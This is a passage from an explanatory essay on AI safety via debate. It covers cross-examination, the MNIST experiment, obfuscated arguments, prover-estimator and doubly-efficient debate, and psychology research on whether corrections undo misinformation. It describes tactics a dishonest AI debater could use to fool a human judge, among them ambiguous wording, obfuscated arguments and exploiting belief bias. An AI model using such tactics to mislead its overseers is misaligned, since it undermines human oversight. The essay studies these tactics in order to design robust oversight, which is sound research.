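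Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous wording. Barnes and colleagues give a small example in which the dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the claim that two of them are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice to reach nine. If it excludes 5, the total adds up, but the claim is false because 7 is the only prime in that range. The dishonest debater would like to use whichever meaning is convenient.

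Their remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before it could know which answer would be useful. In the example, the copy says that "between" means more than 5 and at most 10, which makes the claim about two primes false. If the copy gives a different answer each time, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never misleads, so that good evidence of a lie would settle the matter without the judge having to weigh arguments. Cross-examination seemed to help in several practical cases, though they thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

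Fact-checkers can't use this remedy because people can't be copied. A politician who uses the same word to mean different things to two audiences has usually had time to prepare a story that covers both. This difference is perhaps the best reason to doubt that human arguments are a guide to what machines could do.

### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a serious debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole digit, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in all, to a judge that saw only those pixels. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from random pixels.

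The game had two versions. With precommitment, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge chose between that digit and the true one. Without precommitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The figures below show how often the judge was right.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
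| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in both versions, and it helped much more with precommitment. Some of that extra gain came from an easier task, since the judge had to choose between two digits instead of ten and would be right half the time by guessing. However, the test also favored the liar, who could try all nine false digits and won if any of them worked.

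Precommitment also reduced the effect of who went first. With four pixels and no precommitment, the honest player won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With precommitment, it won 83.8% and 86.7%. The version with precommitment did much better by Kovařík and Carey's test.

The liar's remaining successes were mostly of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. This seemingly neutral rule made such lies hard to refute, because the honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank space where part of the 8 should be.

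The experiment can't show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the liar had almost no opportunity to lie. Apart from naming the wrong digit, the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which genuine pixels to show, which is closer to selective quotation than to lying. The honest player had no other false statements to answer.

Irving and colleagues informally played a game that comes closer to the premise. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and may tell the judge anything about it, but each can reveal only one pixel. Alice truthfully says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the photograph shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another explanation. Each new lie has to agree with more of the picture, while Alice only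 has to describe what is there. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cautions that people find it hard to make up consistent details quickly, but a machine might not.

### No one has to lie, or pretend to know

The forum reader in the previous section objected that debate supplies one deceiver for every truth-teller. The original rules don't require this, because both debaters may choose the true answer, and they will learn to if the truth tends to win. Experimenters who assign one side a false answer create a liar that successful training would have eliminated. They have a good reason to do so, because if an honest debater can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy.

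This reply assumes the premise it is meant to support. Debaters are free to tell the truth in any game, but they will do so only if it wins. Freedom to choose also creates two smaller problems. If both sides are honest for long enough, they may forget how to catch lies, and then one of them can win for a while by lying again. And a debater that picks a wrong answer by mistake can't change it without losing, so it has an incentive to defend the mistake. Irving and colleagues considered using a new pair of debaters at each step, who would have no stake in earlier errors, but a judge would then have to assess each step separately, which may be much harder than deciding who won overall.

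Debaters may also argue that nobody can answer the question. Without this option, a question too hard for both debaters would still produce a winner, and the judge could not tell the winning answer from a well-founded one. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward admitting ignorance, but only if the debater successfully defends the admission. For example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

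In a game with fixed rules, the debaters can test a plea of ignorance directly. Suppose they have a hundred moves to settle who would win from some position in a long board game, and Alice says a hundred isn't enough. They play from that position, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying only to hold out. If she is still in the game after a hundred moves, she was right.

This can make refutation much easier for the honest side. A debater can answer a confident fabrication by showing that nobody could know it, without having to prove it false. The danger is that a debater could say the same of every claim and that judges who like modesty would accept it. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. Developers might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but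 didn't, and its opponent couldn't convince the judge of this.

### A judge with opinions

Unlike most people who see a falsehood online, a debate judge hears every reply, but the judge and the debaters can still misunderstand one another. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science in which the layperson following it picked the liar as the honest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they didn't know about it. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

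Prejudice is harder to deal with. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with something false that the judge already believes. People show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion rather than whether it is valid. Debate may make this worse in one respect, because it follows a single branch and the debaters spend no time on premises they both accept, even though the judge may not.

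The 2018 paper offers several remedies. Developers could take a majority vote of several judges, or give more weight to better ones. Tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness could help identify the better judges, since psychologists have used them to partly predict belief bias. Developers could also change the instructions, because people score higher on some science tests when asked what is known rather than what they believe. They could train judges, or let them improve with practice. If none of this works, it might be enough to know which questions people judge badly and not rely on debate for those.

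Majority voting is the easiest of these remedies to try but the least suited to the problem. If five judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 68% of the time, but if a prejudice triggered by the question lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The other remedies might improve each judge's accuracy, which matters more, but the evidence for them in 2018 came from reasoning tests and science quizzes, in which nobody was trying to exploit the bias.

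Irving and colleagues expect the strongest debaters to learn to influence the judge's prejudices as well as argue about the question. They think this influence would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

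## The conditional case: refutation is cheap only when the flaw can be found

Bob can expose a false count of primes in ten exchanges by repeatedly halving the range, but only if he knows each time which half is wrong. On the conditional view, refutation in general depends on finding the flaw, so debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie holds in some cases and not in others. Good rules can make a flaw easy to state and check, and the premise then holds wherever the honest debater can feasibly find the flaw. Where the honest debater can't, a lie can win even if the judge makes no mistakes.

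### The physics debates

This line of thought started with evidence from debates between people. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on the later stages of OpenAI's experiments, in which people argued about physics problems before judges who couldn't solve them. The first judges, recruited online, gave poor verdicts, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The researchers therefore accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The second requirement ensured that the debated problems were still hard for the judge.

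The researchers spent much of the project closing loopholes. Some dishonest debaters created a false impression using only true statements, so the researchers let the honest side shift the debate to the question of which answer those statements supported. Others could keep returning to the same question to prevent the debate from reaching anything the judge could check, so the researchers made debaters give up part of their score to choose the next topic.

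Probabilities caused a subtler problem. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the exaggerator wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano switched to a logarithmic score, which accounts for how wrong each debater was. Relative to the honest debater, the exaggerator then gains about 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases and loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, and so has a much lower total score.

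Even after all of these repairs, dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, in which neither side could locate the fatal error. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. This was the opinion of the people running the debates, who had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. It also doesn't tell us how often such arguments would win. Still, debaters did use the tactic in real debates.

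### A thousand steps and one mistake

Suppose Alice argues in a thousand steps that a planned dam will hold. Every step sounds right, but exactly one is wrong. Bob has tested a scale model and knows the dam will fail, but he doesn't know which step is wrong. He can challenge any step. If he picks one at random, he has one chance in a thousand of finding the mistake. Otherwise the judge checks the step, finds nothing wrong, and Alice wins.

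Bob could present his test as an argument of his own, but Alice would reply, as Bob does about hers, that it must contain a mistake somewhere, though she can't say where. The judge must also consider the opposite case, where the dam is sound, all of Alice's steps are correct, and Bob is bluffing. If the judge starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, finding one random step correct raises the probability that Alice's argument is sound from 50% to 50.025%. After a hundred correct steps it is about 53%, and it takes 900 to reach 91%. By then the judge has read almost the whole argument, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

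Such arguments are easy to make. Barnes and Christiano give a method in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks another claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false, and otherwise the first is false. She can then split each statement the same way with a new claim, to get four statements of which one is false, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and she has no more idea than her opponent which one is false. In Frankfurt's terms she is closer to a bullshitter than a liar, since she can build the whole argument without finding out which parts are true.

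The rule that one flaw is enough to win doesn't help Bob here. Each extra point in a Gish gallop gives the opponent another claim that is easy to refute, but an obfuscated argument has one flaw however long it is, so each extra step makes the flaw harder to find.

This is a more exact form of the bullshit asymmetry than Brandolini's principle, which gives a single ratio for all nonsense. A debate follows only one branch of the argument, so Alice has to write just two statements per round, or 20 in ten rounds. To be sure of choosing the right branch, Bob has to search the 1,024 statements at the ends of the branches, and on average he will look at about 512 before he finds the false one. With twenty rounds, Alice writes 40 statements and Bob looks at about half a million. All of the extra work is in finding the flaw. Once Bob has found it, he can state it in a sentence, and the judge has only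 one step to check. The asymmetry disappears if Bob knows enough to choose the right half each time, since he then needs only ten choices in a ten-round debate.

Bob could be certain that an argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is. In mathematics, for example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater could say that such a number is prime, divide the possible values of its smallest factor into two ranges, and claim that neither range contains it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. Much of modern cryptography depends on factoring such numbers being too hard.

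Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to defeat debate. A judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is easy but factoring is hard, and would then give little weight to the fact that nobody had found a factor. Physics is harder to handle because an expert may distrust an argument only from long experience of which approaches go wrong, and that experience is hard to convey in a debate. The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. One honest argument in the experiments had around thirty statements with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

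They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition. Later theoretical work has developed both approaches.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the first option with doubly-efficient debate, which limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. One debater writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could check, the other looks for a wrong step, and the judge examines only that part. If solving the problem takes *T* steps of computation, the honest debater can win with roughly *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If *T* is a million, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring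 constant factors. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

In the dam example, Alice would have to write out all thousand steps, and Bob would check every one. That is easy for a thousand steps, but impossible when the argument is too long for the debaters to write down. In one of the paper's examples, a language model drafts a contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions, and the judge would need to see only a few sentences. A complete argument for a large computer program would be much longer, because the debater would have to document how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

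Doubly-efficient debate therefore limits the work needed to find a flaw by excluding arguments that would require too much of it. It also leaves the debater little to state and the judge little to read. But the theory defines a correct step as one that human judgement would approve, so a judge who is persuaded to approve a bad step has not made a mistake under this definition.

### Making the liar find the flaw

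Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) took the second option in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, with rules that no longer require Bob to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
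4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.
5. Alice is paid according to the size of Bob's errors, but only where she named their direction correctly.

For simplicity, we can treat the thousand steps of the dam argument as a single round. Bob says that the dam will fail and gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. Alice has to find a step on which he is badly mistaken. She doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will almost certainly pick a correct step, where Bob is off by a tenth of a percentage point, and earn almost nothing. She loses the debate because she can't locate the flaw, even though not knowing its location helped her before.

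Unfortunately, an honest Alice with a thousand correct steps would do just as badly. Bob could give the same probabilities and again be off by only a tenth of a percentage point on each. The two situations are indistinguishable under the rules, so both arguments are rejected, and an honest Alice has to find a more robust one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being changed from its true value, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. In the dam argument, changing one of the thousand steps at random changes each step with probability 1/1,000 but always changes the conclusion, so *ρ* is 1,000. If 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies find this changes only if at least 150 of the 600 are wrong. That is a quarter of them, so *ρ*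 is only 4.

If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims, she can win against any Bob. If she lies, then for any strategy she uses there is a Bob who can keep her average reward low, whether or not her argument is stable. So instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example of unstable arguments, because every step has to be right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check them instead.

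The guarantee against a lying Alice holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses a procedure nobody could run, because it needs the true answers in advance. Bob's computation is supposed to be comparable to Alice's, but the bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026.

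The same three, with Brown-Cohen, then found a simpler method, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob gives no probabilities. He can either win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick one of her subclaims at random, with odds set by a formula. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support some claim, when in fact most don't. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted in favour, so picking one of these at random has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could reverse the majority and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

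This saves much searching in larger arguments. With five levels and 99 subclaims at each, a full search would cover about 9.5 billion statements. If Bob has a one in four chance at each level, he reaches a false statement in about one debate out of 1,024. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and the guarantee holds for every question.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better on the same argument if human judgement can only be used by asking for it one question at a time. This is the best theoretical support for the conditional view, because it shows that when an argument depends on every step, changing the rules won't make its flaw easy to find. The proof doesn't account for any insight Bob may have into where the flaw is, and a debater as capable as Alice might often have some.

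Both methods reduce the work of finding the flaw, because Bob can win without identifying it himself. He also has less to say, because he gives a probability or chooses a subclaim instead of writing an explanation. The human still has to judge the last subclaim correctly.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge must inspect. In one of its constructions, Alice computes the answer through a long series of simple logical operations, each with two inputs, and writes down every result. Bob names one operation that he says she got wrong. The judge reads which one he named, looks up its two inputs and its result, and checks it.

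For a computation with *s* operations, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits (single yes-or-no values), which is about 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any problem that debate can, in theory, settle efficiently.

The result makes a flaw very easy to state and greatly reduces how much the judge has to read before accepting it. It doesn't make the flaw easier to find, because it assumes that both debaters are all-powerful and that Bob always sees the error. Checking a single logical operation is also much easier than deciding whether a step in an argument about economics is reasonable, even if both count as one query in the theory.

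### What the judge and the debaters must share

A debate can also fail when nobody lies and the judge can check every statement. Kovařík and Carey leave lies about individual facts out of their model because an opponent could point them out and the judge could test them, which grants debate's premise for single facts. An honest debater can reveal every relevant fact and lead the judge to the correct answer if there are no more of these facts than each debater has turns. With even one more, the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible.

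For example, suppose the question is whether the number of cracked bolts in a bridge is odd. A judge who has seen every bolt but one may still have no idea. A judge who expects cracks to be rare will do worse, because after each cracked bolt he feels sure there are no more, then reverses his answer when the next one appears. Whoever reveals the last crack decides the debate. This question is extremely unstable, because changing the state of any one bolt changes the answer.

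Debate does much better when a few facts matter far more than the rest. In one version of the model, each fact can affect the answer half as much as the one before, and each statement reveals one binary digit of a fact. After *N* rounds, the maximum error has shrunk by a factor of 2 to the power √*N*. It is about 3% of the original after 25 rounds and 0.1% after 100.

The judge in this model already understands what every fact means. One critic of debate imagined a time traveller trying to convince a judge in 1800 that he had played the video game Fortnite that day, while an equally well-informed opponent denied it. The judge had never heard of electricity, computers or the internet. The critic argued that debate works only if the debaters can break the subject into parts that the judge can understand and check in a reasonable time, and if the judge is well-meaning and impartial. Debate would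 also fail if the truth took much longer to explain than a simple falsehood.

Rohin Shah replied that the judge only has to find the honest account of electricity more plausible than the dishonest one, not understand electricity. He added that an honest debater can begin by pointing out flaws in the simple story and introduce the alternative theory gradually. The critic dropped most of the objections, and both agreed that the key question was whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

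Shah's reply is persuasive for a judge who is patient and already knows roughly what kinds of things are possible. It is less persuasive for the person in 1800, who would probably find "there is no such machine" more plausible at every stage. The critic at first still worried that a judge who stops listening too early will reward the simple falsehood, but later came to think this worry was weaker, because a debater can refute a lie by showing a large enough flaw in it, without giving a complete alternative.

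Even a few wrong verdicts may cause debaters to make many more mistakes. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters being able to learn it. They study debaters who have to learn from verdicts what will convince the judge. For some problems, debaters who would make *d* mistakes under a perfect judge make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k* if the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong. When a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add little more than *k* mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues built these problems to be difficult, so the multiplication may not be typical, but it shows that a low error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a low one in the debaters.

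Buhl and colleagues treat obfuscated arguments and human error as separate problems in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. They also assume that the debaters did not avoid trying high-reward strategies during training.

To rule out obfuscated arguments, they relied on prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished and whose main theorem later needed correcting. They had no comparable method for human error, so they restricted the AI agent to research questions that don't involve value judgements, on which they expected people to be less systematically biased. Preventing obfuscated arguments wouldn't remove human error, since a judge who is reliably wrong about some kind of final statement will reward the wrong debater however efficiently the debate reaches that statement.

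Their sketch also allows for some errors. The agent would work in an offline data centre that its developers reset regularly, so a few bad answers couldn't do much harm. Even with these precautions, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety in this way.

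## Do people give up a false belief once it is corrected?

Good debate rules can make a flaw easier to find and quicker to state, but the judge still has to stop believing the false claim once a debater has refuted it. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people do this by telling them something false, correcting it, and measuring what they believe afterward.

### The warehouse fire

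The standard experiment is about a fire that never happened. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of 13 short messages about an investigation into a warehouse fire. The students read at their own pace and couldn't turn back. There were three groups, which differed in what they read about a storage closet:

- The control group read in the fifth message that the closet was empty.
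- The immediate-correction group read in the fifth message that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The sixth message said this was wrong and the closet had been empty.
- The delayed-correction group read the same false message, but the correction didn't come until the twelfth.

Everyone then spent ten minutes on an unrelated task before answering a questionnaire. Some questions were about facts in the messages, and others required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions, why the fire was so intense, and why an insurer might refuse to pay. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind per student.

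| | Control | Immediate correction | Delayed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers suggesting carelessly stored materials | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Answers suggesting another reasonable explanation, such as burning stationery | 5.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Direct references to the paint or gas | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

All of the students in the delayed group and 91% of those in the immediate group recalled the correction, and excluding the few who didn't left the pattern unchanged. Students who knew the closet was empty still explained the fire by what they had first been told was in it. Correcting the falsehood immediately worked no better than correcting it later, which suggests that it influenced conclusions people drew after the correction, not only those they had already drawn.

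Johnson and Seifert published a longer paper with five such experiments in 1994, and it became the main reference for the continued influence effect. Its first experiment found a very large effect, *d* = 1.52. (*d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.) *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated that experiment online with 44 French speakers and found an effect less than half as large, *d* = 0.69. The sample was so small that the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

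Their version also measured how much people relied on the falsehood. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the paint and gas. The control group gave those answers 15.8 of the 60 points, close to the 15 they would get if people spread their points evenly. The group that had read the falsehood and its correction gave them 21.7 points, or 36%. Most of that group's points went to the other three answers, but 36% could still be the largest share for any one answer.

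A retracted claim doesn't always keep influencing people. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read an accusation against a person and then a retraction. At first, the accusation made people think much worse of the person. After the retraction, one experiment found a small remaining effect and the other two found none.

### Why a retracted claim keeps its influence

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people keep relying on a falsehood after it is corrected, and both could be true. The first is that people who read about an event build a mental model of what caused what. If a report of a fire says that gas cylinders were present, for example, the cylinders explain the explosions, the toxic fumes and the intensity of the fire. Retracting that claim leaves a gap where the cause should be, and people often prefer a complete story with a wrong part to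 an incomplete one. The second is that the falsehood and the correction are both in memory and compete. The falsehood comes to mind automatically when somebody mentions explosions, while remembering the correction takes effort.

If corrections fail because they leave a gap in the story, filling the gap should help, and it does. People rely less on the gas cylinders to explain the warehouse fire if the correction adds that investigators found evidence of arson, though some influence often remains. Explaining where the falsehood came from doesn't seem to help in the same way. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) presented the warehouse story to 365 Americans as a series of tweets. Some read a plain correction, and others also learned that the false report had been a lie or an honest mistake. All three corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but the researchers found no evidence that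 either explanation improved on the plain correction.

So a debater who wants the judge to stop blaming the gas cylinders should explain what did cause the fire, and exposing the opponent as a liar may not be a good substitute. But if one flaw is enough to win, Bob can win by showing that the closet was empty, and he then has no reason to spend words on the real cause. He usually has his own answer to defend, which gives the judge another explanation, but the true cause may be hard to explain or unknown.

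Until recently the evidence for mental models was indirect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested them by asking 435 people how they interpreted a story while they were still reading it. In the story, a waterworks shut down because of dead fish, one source blamed a company for dumping chemicals, and a second source retracted the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger. Some participants learned which it was just before reading the source's statement, and others only afterwards.

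When people knew in advance how credible the sources were, a credible accuser made the accusation last longer and a credible retractor made it fade more, by about the same amount. When they found out afterwards, neither source's credibility mattered. If the only problem were remembering the correction when making a judgement, learning about the sources late should have helped too. But the mental model doesn't explain everything, because the answers people gave during reading didn't fully account for the effect of a credible retractor.

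This is a problem for debate because a judge who discovers in the last round that Alice has been lying may not go back and discount what she said in the first. A judge might do better than someone reading a news story, since a judge's job is to decide whom to believe. But *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people who were warned in detail at the outset about the lasting influence of retracted claims relied on such a claim less, but still relied on it.

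### What a correction removes and what it leaves

Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 10. Those who have never seen the claim average 2, those who have read it average 7, and those who have read both it and a correction average 4. The correction effect is 3, the drop from 7 to 4. The persistence effect is 2, the remaining gap between 4 and the baseline of 2. Someone could use the same data to argue that corrections work or that they fail, depending on which effect they report.

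To measure both how much a false belief persists after a correction and how much the correction helps, an experiment needs three groups: people who never read the false claim, people who read it and then a correction, and people who read it without a correction. Johnson and Seifert's experiment had no group that read about the gas cylinders without a correction, so it measured only persistence.

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis, combined 52 sets of results from 6,878 people. Misinformation had a very large effect on belief, with *d* between 2.41 and 3.08 depending on the analysis. The effect of correction was between 1.14 and 1.33. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a random person who read the correction would believe the falsehood less than a random person who didn't about 80% of the time. The effect of the misinformation that persisted after correction was between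 0.75 and 1.06. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) that some correction is generally possible "but it's very difficult to completely correct."

Corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation. A conscientious judge who tries to see why the false answer might be right could therefore be harder to correct.

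A second meta-analysis, Walter and Tukachinsky's *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020), found far less persistence. It combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and got a correlation of −.05, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1 and only just distinguishable from zero. Both meta-analyses found that misinformation keeps some influence after a correction, but one estimate is about ten times the other, so they provide very little basis for calculating how much a refuted lie would help a dishonest debater.

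Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's view of the world, and come from whoever spread the falsehood. They work worse when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. In the zero-sum game, a dishonest debater never has a reason to correct itself. Demski's scoring makes conceding better for a beaten debater than continuing to lie, so it might lead the debater to correct its own falsehood, which should persuade the judge more than a correction from its opponent.

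### The dispute over scientific misinformation

In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. It reported that, on average, the corrections did not succeed. The average effect was *d* = 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43, so the data were compatible with no effect. The researchers later found mistakes in how they had coded some results. The corrected version covers 75 studies and 245 effect sizes, and its average is *d* = 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26. The conclusion is the same, though the original figure of 0.19 is still in circulation.

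Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, identified a more serious problem than the coding mistakes. Chan and Albarracín had counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, then averaged them together. In the example above, this means averaging +3 and −2 to get 0.5, although the correction lowered belief by 3 points. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to saying that a diet had no effect on someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five, because the five pounds lost and the five not lost average to zero.

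Simmons separated the two kinds of result in the corrected data and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39. He advises against quoting either number because the studies are so different that their average means little. Still, the data clearly show that people partly change their minds after a correction, even though the same data had seemed to show corrections failing.

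Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend pooling measures of correction with measures of persistence. They say they wanted to know whether corrections defeat misinformation, not just whether they reduce it. A score of zero on their measure means that correction and persistence are equally large. Their main aim was to learn which conditions make corrections work better, and pooling let them use every study. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, while 45% measured only correction and 27% only persistence.

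Their last argument is about publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish the results they hoped for. Studies of correction seemed to be missing cases where corrections failed, and studies of persistence seemed to be missing cases where little persisted. The pooled results looked balanced, but two sets of results that lean in opposite directions tend to look balanced when combined, even if their average means nothing. The argument is more useful as a warning that the separate estimates may both be too high.

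For the correction effect alone, Chan and Albarracín give *d* = 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. (Simmons got 0.48 from the same data because he used a different statistical model.) They say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. Both sides therefore agree that corrections have some effect, but they dispute what the headline number led people to think. Butler and colleagues judged that 35% of the papers citing the 2023 article cited it as showing that corrections do little or nothing for scientific misinformation. Chan and Albarracín checked the same 52 papers and found only six (12%) that did so.

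The lower count seems to be an underestimate. It leaves out papers that were referring to the pooled figure, including one that called debunking "rarely effective at best". It also leaves out a book chapter that Albarracín wrote with another colleague, which described the pooled result as the effect of the correction and noted that it wasn't statistically significant. Since one of the original researchers described the result this way, it is understandable that other readers misunderstood it.

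The table puts the separate estimates side by side, all as values of *d*.

| | Correction effect | Persistence effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017 | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020 | not given | about 0.1 |
| Chan and Albarracín, science only, corrected data | 0.39 | not given |
| Simmons, same data | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Corrections' low effect on science misinformation may be due to prior opinions, which people often have about vaccines but not about a closet invented for an experiment. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research suggesting that debunking may be 60% less effective for real-world misinformation than for misinformation that experimenters invented.

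### Odds of 272 to 1

The 2025 chapter Albarracín co-wrote also gives the most striking estimate of the bullshit asymmetry in this literature. It puts the odds of new misinformation succeeding at 272 to 1 and the odds of a correction succeeding at about 8 to 1, which would make introducing a belief 34 times as effective as correcting one.

The chapter bases these figures on the 2017 meta-analysis. The standard formula for converting *d* to an odds ratio multiplies *d* by about 1.81 and raises *e* to the result. This gives about 267 for the largest misinformation estimate, 3.08, and about 8 for the smallest correction estimate, 1.14, so the figures probably come from these two estimates. The smallest misinformation estimate and the largest correction estimate give 79 and 11, a ratio of about 7 rather than 34.

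Also, an odds ratio measures how much the odds of believing something change, not the chance of success. Comparing 272 with 8 leaves out the meta-analysis's direct measurement of how much belief remained after a correction, a persistence effect of 0.75 to 1.06. Suppose 5% of people would believe a claim without any prompting, which is odds of 1 to 19. The persistence effect multiplies those odds by only about 4 to 7, so 17% to 26% of people would believe the claim after a correction. Multiplying the odds by 272 would instead raise belief to 93%, and then dividing them by 8 would lower it to 64%.

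It also compares new claims with corrections, rather than false claims with true ones. In these experiments people first see the misinformation unopposed, often on a subject they know nothing about. For science, where they know more, the same chapter gives the initial claim odds of only 7 to 1. An honest debater can make new claims too, and should benefit as much as a liar from a judge who has no opinion yet. The figures also don't measure effort, so they can't confirm Brandolini's principle.

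### Repetition and backfire

A debater who can't answer a refutation can always repeat the original claim. People tend to rate statements they have seen before as more true than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of *g* = 0.37 (*g* is almost the same as *d*) after correcting for small studies that exaggerate the effect.

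The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people are doing when they first see or hear a statement. It was 0.47 for people who only read or listened, but 0.10 for people who had to judge whether the statement was true, and that smaller effect could easily have been chance. When people were given some indication that a statement was false, the effect reversed to −0.18, so they rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Telling people afterwards that a statement was false seemed to work well, while attaching a label to it seemed to do little, although Ye and colleagues had only a few results of each kind.

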